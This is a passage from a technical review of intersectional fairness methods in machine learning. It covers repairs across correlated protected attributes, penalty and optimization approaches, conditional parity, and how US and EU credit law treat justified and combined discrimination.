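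Chen and colleagues are right to warn about repairs on whole groups, and the theorem holds for repairs within groups, however strong the dependence. Even when sex and marriage are independent (φ = 0), repairs on whole groups can leave a sex gap. The repair for marriage can move people at different ranks by different amounts, which can reopen the gap if married men and married women tend to have different ranks.

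Repairing within groups has a practical drawback, because the first step requires estimating the score distribution in every cell. With many attributes, the version of the sequence covered by Hu and colleagues' proof needs as much data as any other cell-by-cell correction, even though they present the sequence as a way to reduce the problem of sparse data.

The paper's definition of fairness also doesn't match its solution. It defines total unfairness as the sum of the unfairness on each attribute, and exact fairness as a sum of zero. The lender with parity on both attributes but a gap between cells already meets that definition, so its most accurate "fair" model would be its current one. The paper's formula would instead equalize all four cells and lose accuracy. The optimality result is correct if fairness means parity in every cell.

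### Sequential repair in practice

Hu and colleagues tested their method on census records of 600,041 people in ten southern and western US states, with gender and race as the protected attributes. For each attribute, they compared each group's scores with the whole population's at the same rank, averaged the distances over all ranks, and took the largest group average as the measure of unfairness.

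| Predicting income above $50,000 | F1-score | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute, uncorrected | 0.753 | 0.170 |
| One attribute, corrected | 0.737 | 0.003 |
| Two attributes, uncorrected | 0.753 | 0.354 |
| Two attributes, corrected | 0.730 | 0.009 |

Both gaps nearly disappeared, so any reopening of a gap was tiny in this population. A standard method from the Fairlearn software, applied to the combined groups, reached the same F1-score of 0.730 but left unfairness at 0.207 and took 355 seconds, compared with 11 for sequential repair. For predictions of the logarithm of income, sequential repair reduced unfairness from 0.378 to 0.019 and raised the mean squared error from 0.547 to 0.596.

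Results were worse with more attributes and less data. On a file of 4,464 records with ten attributes, the total remaining unfairness was 1.05, or about 0.1 per attribute. On a bank's file of 45,211 records with four attributes, the total was 0.03. Later repairs may have partly undone earlier ones in the small file, but small samples alone could also explain the difference.

The order of corrections also affects people if a lender or employer stops partway. Correcting only for race lowered the predicted incomes of women outside the racial minority, who would gain from the correction for gender. Women in the minority gained more from the race correction than from the gender correction. Hu and colleagues therefore allow partial repairs, in which the new score is (1 − ε) times the repaired score plus ε times the original. In their example, adding a small correction for gender to the one for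 race kept women's average prediction constant.

In simulated data with three attributes, repairing two of them made the third less fair. The paper attributes this to correlation between the attributes, but it reports only how common each attribute is, not how strongly they are correlated, so readers cannot compare the change with the spillover formula.

Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), in *EquiPy*, describe a free Python package for sequential repair. The package uses the whole-group formula, and its paper repeats the claim that order does not matter. The paper's own example, which predicts the logarithm of income, allows a partial check:

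| | Unfairness by ethnicity | Unfairness by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.437 | 0.347 |
| After repairing ethnicity | 0.047 | 0.338 |
| After repairing sex as well | 0.073 | 0.034 |

Repairing for sex raised ethnicity unfairness to about 56% above its level after the ethnicity repair. Fernandes Machado and colleagues regard this as almost no increase because it is small compared with the original unfairness of 0.437. An increase is consistent with the arithmetic above, but some of it may be noise because the software learns its corrections from one sample and applies them to another. Running the same example in both orders on many random splits would settle the question.

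### Removing several directions from a model

The same problem arises when a developer removes bias directions from a language model's hidden states one at a time. In the earlier example, the overlap c between the gender direction g and the religion direction r is 0.6, and removing gender from the hidden state (2, 1) leaves a religion reading of 0.8. Removing religion then creates a gender reading of −0.48, and removing gender again leaves a religion reading of 0.288. Each round multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the overlap, just as each round of repairs to approval rates multiplies it by φ².

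Null-space projection removes both directions at once. It first finds the part of r at right angles to g and rescales it to length 1:

r⊥ = (r − c g) / √(1 − c²)

h′ = h − (h · g) g − (h · r⊥) r⊥

Both readings are now zero, and starting with r instead of g gives the same result. The squared length of what the projection removes is

(h · g)² + (h · r − c (h · g))² / (1 − c²)

The second term is the additional change to the hidden state from removing religion. It is small when the religion reading is close to the value predicted from the gender reading and the overlap. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, removing two directions leaves most of the hidden state untouched. But a large overlap magnifies errors in the estimated directions, because the formula divides by √(1 − c²). At an overlap of 0.95, an error in r becomes about three times as large in r⊥, and the projection may remove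 useful information instead of bias.

### Penalties for attributes of different types

Sex is usually a yes-or-no attribute in these datasets, ethnicity has several categories, and age is continuous. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, propose training penalties that handle all three. The objective is

minimize L + λ × ψ(Ŷ, S₁, …, S_d)

where L is the prediction loss, S₁ to S_d are the protected attributes, and ψ measures how strongly the predictions depend on them. For ψ they use versions of distance covariance. This compares how far apart people's predictions are with how far apart their attributes are, over all pairs of people. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects curved relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

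The simplest version adds up the distance covariance for each attribute:

ψ = dCov²(Ŷ, S₁) + … + dCov²(Ŷ, S_d)

This amounts to one constraint per attribute, and it misses gaps between cells. If two attributes are strongly dependent, it also counts much of the same gap twice, which effectively raises λ for those attributes.

Another version, CCdCov, joins all of a person's attributes into one list and measures the dependence between that list and the prediction. This measure is zero when every cell has the same distribution of predictions, whether or not the attributes depend on each other.

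A third, JdCov, measures dependence among all the variables together:

ψ = Σ dCov²(Ŷ, S_k) + Σ dCov²(S_k, S_l) + ζ

The term ζ covers combinations of three or more variables. For a yes-or-no decision and two yes-or-no attributes, it is proportional to the square of the average of

(Ŷ − P(Ŷ = 1)) × (A − P(A = 1)) × (B − P(B = 1))

For the lender with parity on both attributes, the first sum is zero but this average is 0.025, so JdCov detects the gap between cells.

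JdCov cannot reach zero if the attributes are dependent, because changing the predictions does not affect the second sum. Lee and colleagues argue that some terms involving the predictions cannot vanish either, which would make training unstable at large λ. Under the usual definition of JdCov, however, those terms are all zero once the predictions are independent of the combined attributes. The remainder is a constant, which does not affect training.

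The results on the COMPAS data fit this reading. The protected attributes were sex, ethnicity and age, and age clearly differed between ethnic groups. As λ increased, JdCov on the validation data fell from 0.0236 to about 0.006 and stayed there, even when training used the CCdCov penalty instead. There was a slight sign of instability with JdCov, as a measure of how much predictions differ between cells rose from 0.0191 at λ = 40 to 0.0196 at λ = 80.

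They also tested both penalties on 100,000 French motor insurance policies, with sex and region as the protected attributes. The model predicted claim counts without either attribute as an input. A standard test found no dependence between sex and region (p = 0.60). The last column below shows how much of the variance in predictions lies between cell averages. Poisson deviance measures prediction error, so lower is better.

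| Dataset and penalty | Prediction quality | Variance between cells |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 66.3% accuracy | 25.0% |
| COMPAS, CCdCov | 63.2% accuracy | 9.1% |
| COMPAS, JdCov | 64.6% accuracy | 10.5% |
| Insurance, none | 0.5450 deviance | 8.1% |
| Insurance, CCdCov | 0.5494 deviance | 0.6% |
| Insurance, JdCov | 0.5538 deviance | 0.6% |

JdCov did well on COMPAS, where the attributes are dependent, and CCdCov did better on the insurance data, where they appear to be independent. If dependence between attributes were a problem for JdCov, we would expect the opposite, though two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

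### One adversary for many groups

The doubly regressing method of Kim and colleagues lets a developer choose any list of groups to protect. They recommend all marginal groups, all groups defined by two attributes, and every cell above a minimum size. A separate penalty for each group would be slow to compute, so they train one adversary for the whole list:

minimize L + λ × (largest value of D over all g and v)

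D is an increasing function of DR² = 2 × |Cov(v · c, g(Ŷ))| / Var(v · c)

Here c records whether a person belongs to each group on the list (1 if they do, −1 if not), v is a set of weights on the groups, and g is a function of the model's score. The adversary chooses g and v to maximize D, while the model learns to make it small. If v puts all its weight on one group, DR² is the difference in the average of g between that group and everyone else. The maximum is therefore at least the largest such gap for any group on the list.

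Strong dependence can make this bound loose. Suppose two attributes each split the population in half, φ is 0.8, and the gap is four points on one attribute and zero on the other. Equal and opposite weights on the two attributes give a DR² of about 14 points, because v · c then varies very little and the formula divides by its variance. The problem may be minor in practice, since the learned weights almost always ended up on a single group in a dataset of online comments.

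On Adult, with sex, race, age and marital status as the protected attributes, the doubly regressing method balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as two simpler penalties. One adds up the gaps on each attribute, and the other targets the largest size-weighted gap in any cell. On Communities and Crime, where most cells are tiny, the method clearly beat the per-attribute penalty on both marginal and subgroup fairness, and the cell penalty on marginal fairness. Its running time grew by only 27% when the number of possible cells rose from 16 to 16,384.

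Kim and colleagues also adapted the method to equalized odds and compared it with FairICP, an earlier method for the same purpose, on the Adult dataset. The fairness columns show the average gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, weighted by group size.

| | Accuracy | Marginal unfairness | Cell unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.5% | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| FairICP | 80.4% | 0.024 | 0.009 |
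| Doubly regressing | 80.4% | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult is already about 76% accurate. Correcting for four attributes lowered accuracy by five points, which is more than half of the original model's advantage over that rule.

### Constraints on millions of subgroups

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, replace penalties with strict limits. Mixed-integer optimization solves problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as a decision that is either 0 or 1. Given enough time, it can prove that a solution is the best possible one. Their objective is

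minimize Σ 1[Ŷᵢ ≠ Yᵢ] / N(Yᵢ), subject to unfairness(S) ≤ γ for every subgroup S

N(Yᵢ) is the number of people with the same true label as person i, so errors on the rarer label count for more. The unfairness measure is the size-weighted one from the previous section. The subgroups are all those defined by one or more attribute values, including marginal groups such as all women.

One of the five datasets has 12 protected attributes and 56 million such subgroups, far too many to list as constraints. The solver therefore starts with none. Whenever it finds a candidate model, it searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, adds a constraint for that subgroup alone, and solves the problem again. On this dataset it needed an average of ten constraints, and no run on any of the five needed more than 47. The number is probably this small because the subgroups overlap. A limit on the gap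 for older women also restricts the possible gaps for women, for older people and for many narrower groups.

The worst subgroup can be found by searching for either the largest size-weighted gap or the largest difference between a subgroup's share of the people approved and its share of those rejected. Němeček and colleagues prove that this difference equals the weighted gap divided by P(Ŷ = 1) × P(Ŷ = 0). The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is the worst by both measures. In the lender's example from the previous section, married men have a weighted gap of 0.025 and the lender approves 40% of applicants, so the difference should be 0.025 / (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.104. Married men are 31.3% of approved applicants and 20.8% of rejected ones, which matches to within rounding.

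The experiments used Californian census data, with 10,000 training records per dataset and a four-hour time limit. Limiting gaps in false-positive rates reduced accuracy modestly, and in some cases hardly at all. The models met the limit on these gaps almost exactly on the training data but slightly exceeded it on new data, mostly by less than half.

The solver also found more unfair subgroups than GerryFair, the software based on Kearns and colleagues' method, when both could define subgroups by a weighted sum of attributes. An audit with GerryFair can therefore pass a model that fails the fairness standard being tested. However, the new approach uses mixed-integer optimization, which suits small, interpretable models much better than large neural networks.

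### When a second constraint is cheap

In case 1, closing the sex gap also closed part of the marriage gap, which suggests that positive dependence makes a second constraint cheaper. One can calculate by how much. Let the cost be the average squared change in people's scores, which equals the increase in mean squared error if the original scores were the best possible predictions. If both attributes split the population in half, the lowest possible costs are

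closing the gap on A alone: G_A² / 4

closing the gap on B as well: an extra (G_B − φ G_A)² / [4 (1 − φ²)]

The numerator of the extra cost is the square of the gap on B that remains after an even repair of A. It is divided by 1 − φ² because the second repair must not reopen the gap on A, so it can use only the part of B that is unrelated to A. The formula for removing a second direction from a hidden state has the same form. In case 1, the first constraint has a cost of 0.0036 and the second adds 0.0024.

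The table gives the extra cost as a percentage of the cost of the first constraint:

| φ | Equal gaps on both attributes | No gap on the second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 178% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 4% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.2 | 150% | 4% |
| −0.8 | 900% | 178% |

Adding a constraint on B to one on A requires little further adjustment to the model when the gap on B is close to φ × G_A, the size that composition alone would produce. If the two gaps are equal, the second constraint therefore requires little adjustment under strong positive dependence and much more under negative dependence. If B starts with no gap, strong dependence of either sign requires a large adjustment, because closing the gap on A opens a large gap on B that the second constraint must then close. A developer therefore needs to know both gaps as well as φ.

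Published results offer only weak tests of this. Chen and colleagues found that the average loss in F1-score roughly doubled when a second attribute was added. The formula predicts this doubling for equal gaps and correlations near zero, like those in their datasets, but one method caused most of the increase.

In Hu and colleagues' census results, the first correction reduced the F1-score by 0.016 and the second by only another 0.007, although unfairness was similar on the two attributes. Positive dependence between the attributes could explain the smaller second reduction, but so could group size. The performance loss from closing a gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the population. This is 0.25 for gender and 0.10 for race, since the racial minority was 10.7% of the sample. Hu and colleagues do not state which attribute they corrected first.

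Results from the two datasets of Lee and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since corrections reduced performance more on COMPAS, where the attributes are dependent, than on the insurance data. However, COMPAS also started with much larger differences between cells, and the study did not measure the performance lost by correcting for one attribute at a time. A proper test would use a single population and report the performance lost by correcting for each attribute alone and for both together, along with φ and the starting gaps.

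## When one protected attribute explains part of another's gap

Adding a constraint on a second attribute makes sense only if the gap on that attribute should close. People disagree about whether gaps by education should close. A lender may have good reason to prefer graduates, and if more men than women hold degrees, that preference alone produces a gap between the sexes.

Suppose a lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women hold degrees. The lender accepts 60% of graduates and 30% of other applicants, regardless of sex. Because more of the men hold degrees, it accepts 48% of men and 42% of women. The table shows what happens if the lender closes either the sex gap or the education gap by raising acceptance rates for everyone in the lower group by the same number of percentage points.

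| | Before | After closing the sex gap | After closing the education gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with degrees | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Men without degrees | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Women with degrees | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Women without degrees | 30% | 36% | 60% |
| Sex gap | 6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Education gap | 30 points | 28.8 points | 0 |

Closing the sex gap barely changes the education gap, and it leaves men six points less likely to be accepted than equally educated women. Closing the education gap removes the sex gap. The dependence is equally strong in both directions (φ = 0.2), but the composition effect also depends on the size of the gap the lender closes. It is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points for closing the sex gap and 0.2 × 30 = 6 points for closing the education gap.

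Education often explains only part of a sex gap. If the lender accepted 65% of male graduates, 55% of female graduates, 35% of other men and 25% of other women, the sex gap would be 16 points. Education would account for six of them, and the other ten would remain between men and women with the same education. Closing the gap in acceptance rates between graduates and non-graduates, with the same adjustments for men and women, would still leave a sex gap of 9.6 points.

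### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates among people who share a feature that the decision-maker considers legitimate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, L = l) for every level l

Here L is the legitimate feature, such as education. The lender in the first example satisfies this rule at first but breaks it by closing the sex gap.

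Equal totals can also hide a conditional gap. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give an invented case with income as the legitimate feature:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
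| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Women's approval rate is 20 points lower than men's at every income level, but women's higher incomes exactly offset this in the overall rate. If income measures how well people qualify, the lender is discriminating against women despite demographic parity.

A real case from the University of California, Berkeley, had nearly the reverse pattern. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) compares several departments and finds that women had the higher admission rate in most of them. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Adjusting for department removes most of the evidence that the departments favored men, but it doesn't settle whether the university should have offered more places in the fields that women chose.

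A lender that prefers graduates usually cannot achieve both conditional and overall parity between men and women. Under conditional parity, the sex gap equals the education gap multiplied by the difference between men's and women's degree rates. If those rates differ, the sex gap is zero only when the education gap is also zero. With three or more levels of education, the sex gap can be zero in other ways, but these still restrict how the lender can treat each level.

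### How FairBiT and FairLeap enforce it

A model that uses only the legitimate feature automatically has conditional parity, but its predictions may be poor. A developer could also train a separate model for each level, which works badly when there are many levels with few people in each. Ghassemi and colleagues instead train one model on all the data with a penalty:

minimize average prediction loss + λ × conditional disparity

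The FairLeap method measures the Wasserstein distance between men's and women's scores at each level and takes a weighted average. For yes-or-no decisions, the distance is the difference in acceptance rates. The weights can greatly change the result. Suppose men's and women's acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points among 100 graduates and by two points among 900 other applicants. The disparity is 11 points if both levels count equally and 3.8 if they are weighted by size. A third option weights each level by the average of its share of the men and its share of the women, so the larger sex does not dominate.

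FairBiT compares men's and women's combined distributions of education and scores. It finds the smallest total change that turns one distribution into the other, and weights changes in education so heavily that it compares people at the same level wherever it can. In the first example, more men than women have degrees, so it has to match male graduates, equal to 20% of all men, with women who have no degree. The 30-point difference between their acceptance rates then adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to the penalty, the same size as the original sex gap. By the paper's formula, FairBiT would push this lender to treat graduates and non-graduates more alike, although the lender already has conditional parity. FairLeap's penalty would be zero.

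The researchers tested both methods on four datasets, including Adult and Communities and Crime, using a small neural network. On all four, FairBiT achieved one of the best trade-offs between prediction and fairness under its own measure of disparity, as did the equal-weight version of FairLeap under its own. Each method has an advantage on its own measure because its training reduces that measure, but both also did well on the other's. The disparate impact remover predicted about as well as an uncorrected model but failed to enforce conditional parity.

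Neither method requires an applicant's sex after training, but the user must choose the legitimate feature, and this choice can determine the outcome. If a lender declares every input of its model legitimate and sex is not among them, the model has conditional parity no matter how few women it accepts.

### Two histories behind the same figures

Fewer women may have degrees in the example because universities rejected women whom they would have admitted as men, in which case the lender's preference for graduates passes on the effect of that discrimination. Or the two attributes may have a common cause, as when age explained the dependence between sex and marriage in the earlier example. If younger people are more likely to hold degrees and a larger share of the male applicants are young, men will be more likely to hold degrees even if there is no difference between men and women of the same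 age.

Both histories fit the same table of sex, education and acceptance. A lender could tell these two apart by recording age, but in other cases it may have no record of the relevant common cause.

The history can affect how creditworthy equally educated men and women are. Suppose ability has the same distribution in both sexes and determines repayment, but universities set a higher bar for women:

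| Ability | Share of each sex | Repay | Men have degrees | Women have degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Bottom | 40% | 40% | No | No |

Among graduates, 90% of women and 83% of men repay, and among non-graduates, 50% of women and 40% of men do. A lender that treats equally educated men and women alike therefore underestimates women's repayment rates at both education levels, and those rates roughly justify accepting women six points more often. If repayment instead depends only on education, the same six-point difference disadvantages men for no reason related to credit.

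A lender could check whether women repay more often than men with the same education, but it has repayment data only for people it accepted. Discrimination at work might also make it harder for women to repay, which would hide their greater ability. Buyl and De Bie describe a similar problem in predictive policing, where arrest records are a biased measure of crime if the police watch one group more closely.

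*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a test that uses a causal graph. A decision passes if it depends only on variables that no protected attribute influences, directly or through other variables. If sex influences education, a lending decision that relies on education fails. If age instead explains the link between sex and education, the decision passes unless age is also protected.

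The causal literature allows an exception for a "resolving variable", which a protected attribute influences in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory. Cooper and Bousdira leave that judgment to experts in each field. A causal graph can show what the dispute is about, but someone still has to decide whether education, for example, is an acceptable reason for a gap.

### When some combinations are impossible

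Cooper and Bousdira mainly study an extreme form of dependence, in which constraints make some combinations of features impossible, such as being on maternity leave without having a job. A standard fairness test changes a protected attribute, keeps the other features the same, and checks whether the decision changes. Constraints can make this test misleading in several ways.

Suppose an agency offers a free course to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Everyone on leave is employed, so removing the reference to leave would not change who is offered the course, even though the rule seems to penalize maternity leave.

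The test can also miss real dependence. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and an employer refuses every woman a bonus. Testing the decision for a woman who took this leave requires a man who is identical to her except for his sex, and no such man can exist. The test therefore detects no dependence on sex in her case, although the employer refused her the bonus only because she is a woman.

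A rule that never mentions sex can also discriminate. In another example, a company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave, except for part-time employees who took it both before and after the birth. The company requires women who give birth to take leave both before and after the birth, and part-time men cannot take both. So among part-time employees who took leave, every man qualifies and no woman does.

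Cooper and Bousdira propose judging a decision by its explanations. An explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the decision, contains nothing superfluous, and is not a special case of a broader explanation. Under their more lenient standard, a decision is fair if at least one explanation contains no protected attribute. Refusing the part-time woman is unfair under this standard, because the only explanation is that she is female and works part-time. Under the stricter standard, no explanation may contain a protected attribute.

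The two standards differ when attributes coincide. If every man and no woman had a degree, "has a degree" and "is male" would explain a lender's decisions equally well, so the decisions would be fair under the lenient standard but not the strict one. When no constraint links protected and unprotected features, both standards always agree with the usual test.

This limits how much the approach can help with the first example. All four combinations of sex and education occur there, so a rule that accepts graduates and rejects everyone else passes every version, as long as education is not a protected attribute. The paper describes such partial correlations as a more general problem and leaves them for later work.

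### Adjust, refuse to adjust, or protect education itself

The argument for adjusting is that a lender should treat equally qualified people alike. If education predicts repayment, the lender has a legitimate interest in it, and the lender did not cause the difference in degrees. Closing the sex gap would require accepting 30 more women, 12 of whom have degrees. The 200 men without degrees would gain nothing, although they had the same 30% acceptance rate as women without degrees.

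The argument against adjustment is that it makes past disadvantage look like a neutral fact. A woman who was denied a university place because of her sex would then be denied a loan for the same reason, and no one would be held responsible. Buyl and De Bie describe the underlying choice as one between giving groups equal amounts and taking account of their need, status and contribution. They also note that studies of public opinion generally find no consensus on what makes an algorithm fair.

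Protecting education in its own right avoids treating equally educated men and women differently, and it directly helps everyone without a degree. It also changes many more decisions. If the lender can accept only 450 people, closing the sex gap moves 15 acceptances from men to women, while closing the education gap moves 75 from graduates to non-graduates. A lender that can no longer prefer graduates also loses whatever information a degree gives about repayment. Some people object that education, unlike sex or race, is partly a choice.

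Evidence can settle some versions of this dispute. If education does not predict repayment, the lender has no good reason to use it, and dropping it closes both gaps. If women repay more often than men with the same education, adjusting for education fails by its own standard, because it treats people with unequal qualifications alike. The dispute is hardest to resolve when education predicts repayment equally well for both sexes but past discrimination explains who is educated. Repayment data cannot settle that case, because the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of that discrimination.

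### When a change in another group's gap is a wrong

A spillover needs the same scrutiny as the original gap. In case 1 of the spillover arithmetic, closing the sex gap removed the part of married applicants' lead that came from the larger share of men among them. Married applicants' approval rate still rose, and if differences in repayment didn't justify the preference for men, the part of the lead they lost was unearned.

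In the reject option example, by contrast, non-white men have a strong claim that the lender wronged them. Their approval rate was already much lower than white men's, yet it fell 24 percentage points while white men's fell eight. The method selected them because the model's predictions for them were uncertain, which is a poor reason to make them bear most of the burden.

In Case 3, closing the sex gap exposed a penalty for married applicants that already existed within each sex. This is a reason to change the target. Undoing the repair would only hide the penalty again. The lender should find out whether anything justifies the penalty and, if not, correct it as well.

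To make these distinctions, a lender needs each group's rate before and after the intervention, including the rates for groups defined by more than one attribute. After the lender in the first example closes its sex gap, men who fare worse than equally educated women have the strongest complaint, but their disadvantage doesn't show up in either the sex gap or the education gap.

### Justified factors in US law

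American law separates justified gaps from unjustified ones through disparate-impact liability, which covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group and lack a legitimate justification. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirement was related to the work. In 2015 the Court confirmed that disparate-impact liability applies under the Fair Housing Act.

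For credit more generally, the federal position changed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test" from its regulation implementing the Act and declared that the Act does not provide for one. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if a lender uses it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. The change took effect on July 21, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

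The CFPB argues that the Act's text refers to discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, without mentioning effects. It also worries that lenders would consider those characteristics when setting policy because they fear liability. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that directs courts to Griggs as a guide, and argue that effects matter more as lenders adopt complex AI systems. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

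The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

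Disparate-impact liability still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes, so a mortgage lender may have to justify a preference for graduates. This raises the same dilemma as the first example. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

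Age is the only protected characteristic that the CFPB's commentary allows as a variable in a credit scoring system, so a lender could not close its sex gap by adding points to women's scores. It could stop using education, however, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require lenders to prefer graduates.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) has a separate rule for marital status, which requires lenders to evaluate married and unmarried applicants "by the same standards". The 2026 amendment did not change that paragraph. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2008) describes a bank whose loan officers broke the regulation by accepting only spouses as co-applicants on unsecured loans. The same standards can still produce different approval rates, for instance if married applicants have higher incomes. Under the CFPB's reading, an unintended spillover onto married or single applicants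 would not by itself violate the Act, but using separate cutoffs to correct it probably would.

### EU credit law and combined discrimination

The European Union's new consumer credit rules leave more room to challenge a neutral criterion. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) prohibits discrimination in the conditions for obtaining credit on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but permits different conditions that are "duly justified by objective criteria". These rules have applied since November 20, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*. Article 21 names sex and age but neither education nor marital status, although its list is open-ended. For sex, a 2004 directive on goods and services also prohibits neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate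 aim. A lender that prefers graduates would therefore need evidence that education predicts repayment, and might have to show that a less harmful criterion would not be enough.

Neither US nor EU law deals clearly with discrimination based on a combination of protected attributes. In DeGraffenreid v. General Motors (1976), a US federal court refused to let Black women combine claims of race and sex discrimination. The company had hired women, but they were white. Some later American courts have accepted combined claims. In Parris v. Trinity College Dublin (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that two grounds together cannot establish discrimination when neither does so alone. A 2023 EU directive recognizes intersectional discrimination, but only in pay.

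The CFPB's 2026 rule mentions combinations of protected attributes only when restricting special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to people who would otherwise not get it. For-profit lenders can no longer base eligibility for these programs on race, color, national origin or sex, "or any combination thereof", so they cannot lawfully limit a program to Black women or to women in general.

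The lender with parity by sex and by marital status but a 20-point gap for married women shows how the Act applies to combined groups. If the lender deliberately rejects married women, it treats them worse than married men because of sex and worse than single women because of marital status, and either ground is enough for a claim. If a neutral model produces the same gap by accident, the Act provides no remedy under the CFPB's reading.
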